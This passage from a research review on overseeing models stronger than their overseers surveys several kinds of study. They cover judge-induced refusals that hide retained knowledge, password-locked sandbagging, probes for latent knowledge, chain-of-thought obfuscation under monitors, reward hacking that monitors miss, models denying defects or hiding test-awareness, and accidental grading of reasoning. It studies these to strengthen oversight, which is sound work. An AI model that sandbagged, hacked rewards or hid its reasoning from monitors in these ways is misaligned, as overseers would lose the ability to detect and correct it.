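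Other studies disagree about which stage of training matters most. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7B models write very short stories at each stage and measured how predictable the stories were to an unrelated model. After training on examples, stories from one family became 9% less surprising per token, and those from the other 25% less. Preference training then slightly reversed the change. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more varied than the text they are supposed to match. The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the kind of training.

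### Would expert raters produce a different model?

Readers without expertise sometimes prefer writing that is easier to understand. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that lay readers gave higher ratings to poems ChatGPT had written in the style of famous poets than to poems by the poets themselves. They suggest that the AI poems were more straightforward, and that readers may have mistaken the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence. If so, this is a case of overseers rejecting good work because they can't follow it. But Porter and Machery didn't train a model on the ratings, so their study shows only what such raters might reward.

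Few studies directly compare experts with other raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a study in which AI judges of creative writing agreed poorly with professional writers, which matters because AI judges often stand in for human raters. Juzek and Ward point out that raters may not share the tastes of users, many of whom now find words like "delve" irritating. Wen and colleagues chose evaluators with relevant experience and acknowledge that they did not study how the results change with more or less capable evaluators.

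No study seems to have varied the raters' expertise and then measured the complexity of the trained model's answers, though this would be the most direct test of whether models simplify their answers under human oversight. Researchers could have experts and lay people rate the same answers, train one copy of a model on each set of ratings, and compare the reading level, vocabulary, accuracy and choice of method in the two copies' answers at equal length. Mathematics would suit this test well because researchers could compare raters who know only induction with raters who also know generating functions.

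The result is hard to predict because lay raters may respond differently to different kinds of work they can't follow. They might reject a difficult poem but trust a difficult proof, because they expect proofs to be difficult.

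## Is ability that the overseer does not reward lost or only unused?

When training stops a model from giving answers it used to get right, the knowledge behind them often survives. In one large study, a model trained with a judge learned to say "I don't know" to almost every question in one category. When the researchers blocked those words, the model correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. But some training destroys knowledge, and a skill that training never exercises may not develop.

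Researchers can check whether an ability survives in four main ways: by blocking the evasive answer, asking many times, fine-tuning the model (giving it a little extra training) or examining its internal state. If the ability appears, it was probably there already, unless the test supplied it. If it doesn't, another test might still find it.

### A model that stopped naming capitals

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in 814 runs. The models had to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the overseer accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the overseer was more likely than not to accept the answer. The overseers included an answer key,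 several judge models and sets of verdicts that the researchers had edited by hand.

Most of the judges were slightly larger than the policies. At their normal settings, they accepted many wrong answers, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter, until they accepted as few as 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At that setting, a Qwen judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely.

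Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. The Llama policy got 12 of these right, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Yue and Vance also asked about former states that had not come up in training. Before training, the policy correctly named 187 of their capitals. After training, it refused to name 98% of those 187, including the capitals of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, but only about 1% of the present-day capitals it had named correctly before.

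To find out whether the policy could still answer, the researchers prevented it from writing the first word of any refusal. It then gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, usually in the same words as before training. Across four strict judges, the figure was 95% for Llama and 90% for Qwen. Blocking a word adds no information about geography, so the knowledge must have survived. The test requires an evasion with a recognisable form, so it wouldn't work on a policy that hid its ability by writing plausible wrong answers.

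The problem wasn't visible in the overall results. Per 100 new questions, policies trained by strict judges refused 25.5 that they could answer correctly, while policies trained on an answer key with random rejections added refused 26.6 at the same overall refusal rate. With random rejections alone, Llama lost about half of the former-state capitals and Qwen lost 19%, so strictness explains part of the loss. The rest is explained by which correct answers the judges rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected the same ones.

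### Changing only twelve verdicts

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance removed the judge. They copied one strict judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers about former states. Each result is the average of two runs:

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
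|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The policies refused no more than 6% of present-day capitals in any of these conditions. The runs varied, and one Llama run with no rejections still lost 54% of the former-state capitals. The effect was clearer when the researchers copied a more lenient judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key. With that judge, Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

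The reward may explain why just a few rejections make a difference. Suppose the policy can recognise that a question is about a former state but can't predict which answers the judge will reject. If the judge accepts all 12 right answers to the 17 training questions, answering earns an average reward of about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for refusing. If the judge rejects four of the 12, the average falls to about 0.47, and refusing every such question earns slightly more.

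The same reasoning predicts that a policy will turn a judge's tendency to reject some kinds of answer into a rule. After training with one judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state capitals it knew but only 5% of the present-day ones. The judge would have rejected 84% of the former-state capitals and 46% of the present-day ones, a much smaller gap. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted, and Qwen refused 31–58%. But a simple rule based on expected reward, which Yue and Vance tested, didn't explain the differences between judges, so this reasoning can be only part of the explanation.

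The policy had learned to refuse because of how its judge scored a category of questions, not because it had converged to the judge's level of knowledge. On a separate set of trivia questions, the Qwen judge rejected many right answers at its strictest setting, but it could answer 67–81% of those questions correctly itself.

### How little of the overseer's knowledge carried over

An overseer that knows the answers may do little to teach a policy which of its own answers to trust. Yue and Vance compared trained policies with a simple rule applied to the untrained one: sample 32 answers to each question and refuse the questions where the samples agree least. The rule refused as many questions as the trained policy did. On a scale where answering everything correctly scores 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule on average. Those trained by Claude Sonnet,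 a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge could see the right answer scored 1.0 above.

Some of the policies' answers changed from wrong to right, but nearly as many changed from right to wrong. The researchers estimate that the overseer's knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Rewards can only reinforce answers the policies already give, and the overseer can't help when the policies face a new question. Training mostly taught the policies to do in one attempt what they could already do by comparing 32 attempts.

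The policy could serve as its own overseer. Yue and Vance rewarded it for giving the answer that at least 20 of its 32 original samples agreed on, or for saying "I don't know" if there was none. On average, this worked about as well as using the answer key, although it was 3.4 points worse in one of six comparisons, where the policy had been overconfident. The policies lost only about a tenth of the former-state capitals they knew.

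The form of answers did carry over to new questions. When the reward favoured long answers, all eight policies gave longer answers there too. One judge led Llama to answer in full sentences, and Llama then correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Yue and Vance read 14 of these answers, and most simply corrected a year or a place. Training with this judge seems to have led Llama to use knowledge that it had left out of its shorter answers.

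These results concern isolated facts, and knowing one country's capital doesn't help anyone work out another's. Skills such as mathematics carry over to new problems much more readily, as Kenton and colleagues found when they trained policies with an answer key. So the finding that an overseer's knowledge barely spreads may not apply to skills.

### Asking many times

A model may occasionally reveal knowledge that its usual answer hides. Developers in China train their models to avoid or misrepresent topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) asked such models 90 questions on these topics, ten times each. It counted a fact as revealed if a model stated it correctly more often than contradicted it.

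An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, and 73% afterward. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them before the fine-tuning. Having the model continue a plain text instead of replying as a chatbot also worked, as did first showing it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. Both of these methods are simpler than fine-tuning, and they also worked on much larger models. No method removed all the false answers.

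The study shows that suppressed knowledge can survive in models that companies release. But the researchers mostly chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the results don't show how often this happens in general.

Repeated sampling can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Researchers should therefore compare the model's success rate with that of random guessing, or require the right answer to be more common than wrong ones, as Casademunt and colleagues did.

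### Recovering ability with a few examples

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created models whose hidden ability they could measure. They trained a strong model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Anyone who didn't know the password would have seen a 7-billion-parameter coding model, for example, write programs like those of a model with 1 billion parameters.

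The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. When the task required a long answer, such as a program, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, sometimes including those locked with a different password.

Examples that were often wrong, or that the model couldn't imitate well, restored less of the ability, no matter how many there were. Examples from a weaker model still raised the locked model above the weaker model's level, probably through weak-to-strong generalisation. When good examples weren't available, reinforcement learning usually recovered most of the ability, but only if the model's attempts were good enough to start with. Recovery may therefore be least reliable for abilities that no person can demonstrate.

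Fine-tuning can also teach an ability instead of revealing it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability and one without it can start with the same score and both improve with more data. Revealing a hidden ability may take much less data than teaching a new one, so a useful control is to give the same examples to a model known to lack the ability. Another control is to use examples that don't contain the answers, as Casademunt and colleagues did.

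More recent methods change the model's internal activity directly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested one such method on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that it recovered as much ability as fine-tuning did. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) recovered hidden abilities by switching off some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. It chose the heads whose connections to the rest of the network changed most when the model hid its ability.

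Password-locked models may overstate how easily an unrewarded ability can be recovered. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that they may be easier to unlock than models that come to underperform on their own. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, the training that hid the ability also exercised it, because the model still produced strong answers whenever it saw the password. A model whose overseer never rewards an ability does not get this practice.

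### Looking inside the model

A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read information from a model's internal activity, such as whether a statement is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built a probe without using any right answers, by looking for a pattern that took opposite values for a statement and its negation. The probe stayed accurate even when a prompt led the model to answer incorrectly.

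Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, applied probes to models that had learned from a fallible teacher. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, the models learned to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes only on "Alice" prompts and then used them on "Bob" prompts.

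The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the performance gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts. When the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. This is encouraging because people can label easy questions even when they can't check hard ones. Results varied by subject, and the same probe recovered only 40% on science questions. As with the password-locked models, training also continued to exercise the correct behaviour, here under Alice's name. If a teacher made the same errors in every context, there might be less correct knowledge for a probe to recover.

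Training on human preferences may also make a model's statements diverge from what its internal state indicates. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that such training made models assert claims more often, especially claims for which their measured internal belief was low.

A badly trained probe can make knowledge that a model still has look lost. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for telling an ally whether a secret value was 0 or 1 and for telling a rival the opposite. A probe trained on conversations with the ally had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same internal activity, which indicates that the model still represented the truth.

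With the ally, the true answer and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the first probe couldn't tell them apart. The second probe learned from labelled examples of lies, which an overseer who can't check the answers wouldn't have. Choosing an earlier layer, or stage of processing, may help. Probes trained only on truthful contexts worked better on middle layers than on late ones in Mallen and colleagues' study, and Jayabahu's ally-only probes also worked at earlier layers.

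A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. A probe can also detect that a question is familiar rather than that an answer is right. *Inside-Out* (2025) therefore trains probes on questions the model can answer, pairing the model's right answer with a wrong one from repeated sampling.

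Sometimes unused ability can be detected without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, and half of those answers were wrong. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. But the model's preference for "yes" was also stronger when the conclusion was valid, and the strength of that preference alone gave an AUC of 0.89. Requiring a stronger preference before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

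Villuri and colleagues also asked the model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. When the path was long, neither the model's preference nor a probe did much better than chance, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.58. The model had apparently not worked out the answer. But it had to answer immediately, so it might still have succeeded by writing out each step.

### When knowledge really disappears

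Yue and Vance found that in some runs the model lost ability rather than only leaving it unused. On one set of questions, the answer key marked more than a third of right answers wrong, and four of the six Qwen policies trained with it learned to say "I don't know" to everything. When the researchers blocked that reply, these policies got 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

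Most of the study's runs included a penalty for moving far from the original model. In two Llama runs without it, training with a lenient judge reduced accuracy on new questions from 75% to 39%, although accuracy did not fall in two similar Qwen runs. The capitals may therefore have survived partly because of this penalty, and less restrained training could do more damage.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, help explain why some forgetting is reversible. They trained a small model on invented biographies and then on new ones. In one version, one group of the old people had home towns and employers from a different list than the new people's. The model's recall of that group collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The old facts never reappeared in training, so they must have survived the collapse.

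In a simplified version of the model, the internal cue for each fact is

√α·μ + √(1−α)·e

where μ is a direction that all the cues share, e is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the cues have in common. Two cues overlap by about α, so learning a new fact also shifts the model's representations of the old ones. If all the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, these shifts add up in a single direction. The new kind of answer then crowds out the old, but the differences between the old facts remain. Subtracting the common shift brings most of them back. Training also makes small changes specific to each fact, and these build up into a lasting loss.

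Learning to say "I don't know" may be an extreme case of a common shift, because every refused question gets the same new answer. Palit and colleagues didn't test this, but in one of their experiments, a pretrained language model with 1 billion parameters kept getting worse at recalling old facts even after it had learned all the new ones. Removing a single direction from each change to the model's weights restored most of the old facts. A long decline in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, although the lasting damage grows with further training.

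Knowledge that training doesn't exercise seems especially vulnerable. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 database codes for gene-related terms that a model knew before fine-tuning. The model began to get 24 wrong, and codes missing from the training data were much more likely to be affected. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that training on unfamiliar facts makes models forget facts they already knew. Wrong answers alone don't show whether this knowledge was erased or only became hard to retrieve.

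A model that learns from its own answers can also reinforce its mistakes. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training a model on the majority vote among its own answers first improved its performance, then made it collapse as the votes became less accurate. Leaving out the wrong votes kept training stable. Yue and Vance may have avoided this problem by collecting all the votes before training began.

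An ability may also be missing because the overseer never rewarded it, so training never developed it. A policy that gets no reward for proofs by generating functions may still retain the method from its original training, and a few examples might bring it back. But it won't have gained the skill that comes from practising such proofs on thousands of problems, so these tests could not recover that skill. The 4.7-point gap between Kenton and colleagues' judge-trained and answer-key policies could reflect unused ability, undeveloped ability or both.

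## When reasoning is trained under a monitor, does it disappear or go out of sight?

Training a model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can remove the visible signs of misbehaviour while much of the misbehaviour continues. Reasoning can also fail to reveal misbehaviour in models trained without a monitor. Two studies from 2026 partly reversed this. One mostly made the same misbehaviour visible, while the other also changed how models behaved. How much a model can hide depends largely on whether it must write out its reasoning to do the task.

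### What a penalty on bad reasoning teaches

Reasoning models often write out what they are about to do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples, and say that monitors that read such text can catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only a model's actions. A developer who finds these sentences during training may be tempted to penalise them.

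An OpenAI team tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). When training penalised reasoning that a monitor had flagged, the visible statements of intent disappeared but much of the misbehaviour remained. Researchers call this *obfuscated reasoning*.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose cheating on a programming task earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the monitor flags the reasoning. If the monitor flags every cheat, cheating earns 0.5, which is less than honesty earns. If it flags one cheat in ten, cheating earns 0.95 on average. Cheating earns more than honesty whenever the monitor flags fewer than 80% of cheats, so the policy can raise its reward either by cheating less or by getting flagged less,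 and the second can raise it more.

### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

Leading developers therefore try to keep chains of thought away from the graders that set the reward. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had sometimes failed to do so.

In April, Anthropic disclosed in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office work, using a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

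The company later found more leaks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's August estimates. They range from 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview, with 2.7% for the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He describes these figures as lower bounds.

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One possible sign of a change came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But it was also much more capable than those models, so this result alone can't show how much of the change came from the exposure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had concluded by August that the exposure substantially damaged the model's monitorability, although it saw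 no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward functions would probably have revealed the error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 misses all of them only about 0.02% of the time. But an earlier leak in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the reward changes, a test that could run at scale.

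The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then scanned its past training runs with a new detection system and found that some of its graders had read chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's findings. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

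The reviewer says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare to show up in an average. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized only those mentions, the penalty would affect about 15 in every million episodes. In a large enough training run, that might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals, with little change in the monitorability score. The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

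Both Redwood posts suggest that ordinary training on outputs, which no developer can avoid, may be a bigger threat than accidental grading because it could do more to change what models write in their reasoning.

### When graders see only the output

OpenAI had proposed keeping reasoning monitorable by training only against monitors that can't see the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't enough, for two reasons.

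One is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too.

The other is that rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Each word depends on the words before it, and a high reward normally makes the whole response more likely, including the reasoning. Suppose the grader gives 1 to an output that looks safe and 0 to any other, and outputs look safe 50% of the time when the reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut and 80% of the time when it doesn't. Reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut then earns 0.8 on average instead of 0.5, even though the grader doesn't read the reasoning.

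Drori and colleagues introduce mitigations for these two problems and report a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with regular training. In principle, a developer could stop habits from spreading by having separate networks write the reasoning and the output. To keep the wrong credit from reaching the reasoning, the developer could apply the penalty for unsafe outputs only to the words of the output, while still applying the reward for doing the task to both the reasoning and the output.

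Obfuscation may spread beyond the tasks used in training. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues in which obfuscation learned from output supervision carried over to new tasks.

Other parts of the training setup may matter too. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit those weaknesses, but the models learned to do so anyway. The model's reasoning stopped matching its output in a run that penalised it for moving away from its original behaviour, but not in a run without the penalty. Perhaps the penalty kept the reasoning close to the original model's while the reward changed the output, but a comparison of two runs can't establish that.

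### A wrong reward without any monitor

In the experiments by Yan and Hewitt, nobody graded the reasoning or tried to make the outputs look safe. The reward was simply *misspecified*, meaning that it favoured something other than the stated task. They trained three open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on three tasks:

| Stated task | What the faulty reward favoured | Outputs that hacked the reward |
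|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Score two replies that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's reply to Claude's | 93–100% |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% |

Copies trained on the correct reward never hacked in the first two tasks but hacked 11–15% of the time in programming. A monitor then read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. On average, it flagged only 18% of the hacks.

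Most of the reasoning was about the task as stated. Models discussed staying within the word limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped only a little. It didn't help at all when the models were scoring replies, because their reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a reply.

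The 18% figure matters for tasks where the output is hard to check and the reasoning is the best evidence available. It would be less worrying if overseers could always check the output, as they could here by counting the words to catch every overlong answer.

The low scores did not depend on an open conflict between the prompt and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but still rewarded long answers, the monitor did worse with two of the models and better with the third.

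Another experiment tested whether the reasoning contributed to the hack without stating it. The researchers gave reasoning from the trained models to an untrained one and let it write the output. On the word-limit task, reasoning that never stated the faulty aim made the untrained model exceed the limit about as often as reasoning that did. The reasoning that didn't state the aim listed many topics to cover, which led to a long answer. The relevant information was still in the text, but the monitor usually failed to recognise its significance.

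### Training a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt noticed that models mostly reason about what is in their prompt. Their remedy, *reward description training*, therefore puts a description of the actual reward there. It doesn't require anyone to know in advance what is wrong with the reward:

1. During an ordinary training run, save outputs and rewards for 50 held-out questions every ten steps.
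2. Pick the five questions whose rewards varied most, and have another language model propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when it appears in the prompt.
4. Start training again from the original model. Put the description in the prompt for half of the attempts, but update the model as if it had never been there.

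The last step teaches the model to mention the reward even when the prompt doesn't describe it. Only half of the attempts have the description in their prompt. If all of them did, nearly every attempt would mention the reward, and training would have almost no attempts without a mention to compare them with.

The descriptions were often accurate. One description for the scoring task was that the reward favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality. After the new training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacks instead of 18%. The average score for detecting hacks rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the score for identifying which reward had trained the model rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

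False alarms also increased. In the scoring task, a description of the *correct* reward told models to aim for a tie regardless of quality, which was right for these particular pairs but sounded suspicious to the monitor. In programming, some apparent false alarms were unsuccessful hacks, in which the model tried to fail only some of the tests but failed all of them.

The models still hacked in 79% of cases, down from 87%, so this training mostly exposed the behaviour without stopping it. A developer who has an accurate description of a faulty reward could also repair it, which would usually be better than training a model to disclose that it is exploiting the fault. The method seems most useful when a repair is difficult, or for discovering that one is needed.

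### The same behaviour made visible, or different behaviour?

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways reasoning can become easier to monitor. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In *replacement*, the model switches to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour.

Their own training method can produce either. It rewards reasoning that makes the output easier to predict, as measured by mutual information, and concentrates on a model's least informative responses. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, because it could otherwise raise its score by inventing a private code. The method uses no monitor and no examples of misbehaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

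Anwar and colleagues first tried to undo the effects of training a model to reason briefly, which developers often do because long reasoning is expensive. When they trained GPT-OSS-120B this way, its monitorability rating on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 72.5% of the savings. Simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with their method in this experiment, so much of the benefit may have come from letting the model write more.

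Length explains much less in their other two tests. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to cheat on programming tasks under pressure from a monitor. In the other, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. It had trained on invented documents, some of which described a monitor and a threat of shutdown, but nobody had rewarded or penalised its reasoning.

| | Programming, before → after | Customer support, before → after |
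|---|---|---|
| Cheating, or denial of a defect | 86.3% → 26.6% | 55.6% → 24.5% |
| Share of these cases the monitor flagged | 1.4% → 37.4% | 39.5% → 93.1% |
| Unflagged cases per 1,000 | 851 → 167 | 336 → 17 |

In programming, the share of honest programs the monitor wrongly flagged rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. A comparison model that learned to write equally long reasoning had a detection rate of just 3.9%.

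The last row, calculated from the two above it, helps separate replacement from revelation. In programming, the fall in cheating alone would have reduced the unflagged cases from 851 to about 262 if the monitor's detection rate had stayed the same. Better detection accounts for the further drop to 167. In customer support, the fall in denials alone would have reduced the unflagged cases from 336 to about 148, and better detection accounts for the further drop to 17. Replacement therefore accounts for much of the drop in both tests, especially in programming. These calculations can't show that any particular cheat became visible, because the cheats that remained may have been easier to spot all along.

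Anwar and colleagues found more direct evidence of replacement in a further experiment, which combined the reasoning of one version of the programming model with the code-writing of another. Most of the improvement came from the new reasoning. The old version could already turn that reasoning into correct code, so changing which version wrote the code made little difference. The model had been able to solve many of these problems honestly, but its training had favoured cheating. Programs that really worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6% of the total, and those that neither cheated nor worked rose from 2.5% to about a quarter.

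The penalty on new meanings was important for this result. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining cheats but wrongly flagged 20.1% of other programs, and only 20.7% of programs worked. In customer support, however, removing the penalty led the model to disclose every defect in the test.

Reasoning that drops out of a monitor's view may still exist in some form, or the behaviour may never have needed it. Revelation doesn't settle which is true, because it requires only that the behaviour stays the same. For example, Yan and Hewitt's models may have favoured Gemini's replies out of habit, with no hidden thought about the reward. Their second round of training would then have taught them to state an aim they had never reasoned about.

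The gains also appeared in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicted from partial reasoning whether the model would respond safely. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75%, even though the reasoning became shorter. Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish whether such gains last through continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

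### Can a model hide reasoning that it needs?

Korbak and colleagues argue that there is a limit to what models can hide. They distinguish a model's *propensity* to reason in writing, a habit that training can change, from the *necessity* of doing so on tasks it can't complete otherwise.

Models must write out some of their reasoning because of the design of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. It processes text through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only after the model has written it as a word and read it back, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. This would help overseers if the most dangerous acts, such as a long sabotage plan, need that kind of reasoning and the model writes it in language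 people can understand.

Anthropic's April update contains evidence for the argument. Mythos Preview could handle much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it. Replacing its reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance in mathematics, which suggests that the model wasn't using a private code there. A 3.8% success rate at secret side tasks is also still low.

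METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for current models.

However, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview benefits slightly from meaningless filler, such as a repeated "1 2 3", in place of reasoning. The model can apparently do some useful work while processing the filler, though not a long sequence of dependent steps. Some harmful acts don't need such a sequence. Anthropic gives subtle underperformance as a possible example, and Yan and Hewitt's models needed no elaborate plan to write too much or favour one company's replies.

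Models can also think something relevant without writing it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without mentioning this in its reasoning, according to tools for reading its internal activity. So a monitor can't treat silence as evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. This is consistent with the argument from necessity, because a suspicion can form in a single pass through the layers.

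This evidence suggests that models are more likely to obfuscate what they disclose out of habit than reasoning they need to write out to complete a task. Redwood Research similarly guesses that training on chains of thought will mostly change what models tend to write rather than how much they can reason without writing it down.

As models learn to do more within a single pass, fewer tasks will require written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra already seems to need less of it than earlier models. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to.

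Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because it depends on how developers currently build and train models. Heavier training on verifiable rewards could move reasoning away from readable language, since models don't need such language to reach correct answers. Rewarding brief, tidy or inoffensive reasoning could make it less informative. Showing the reasoning to users could have the same effect, because developers would face pressure to make it look acceptable. New models that pass numbers directly from one reasoning step to the next might not need to write anything down.

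They think a developer might reasonably grade a model's chain of thought if doing so greatly improved the model's behaviour and made it only slightly harder to monitor.

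## What follows for overseeing systems stronger than their overseers?

A developer can oversee a model that is stronger than its judge, but each method has a drawback. Limiting the model to steps whose value the overseer can foresee rules out good strategies that would have surprised the overseer. Checking the work with a program sacrifices little of the model's skill, but someone must first state the goal formally. Asking a weak model for criticism instead of verdicts takes few resources, but there is limited evidence that it helps.

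### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

Some reward hacking takes several steps, none of which looks bad by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), that removes the incentive for such hacking even when the overseer can't recognise it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. MONA trains each step on

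immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the step will help later on. What actually happens later doesn't affect the step's reward, so the policy gains nothing by setting up a trick that pays off three steps from now.

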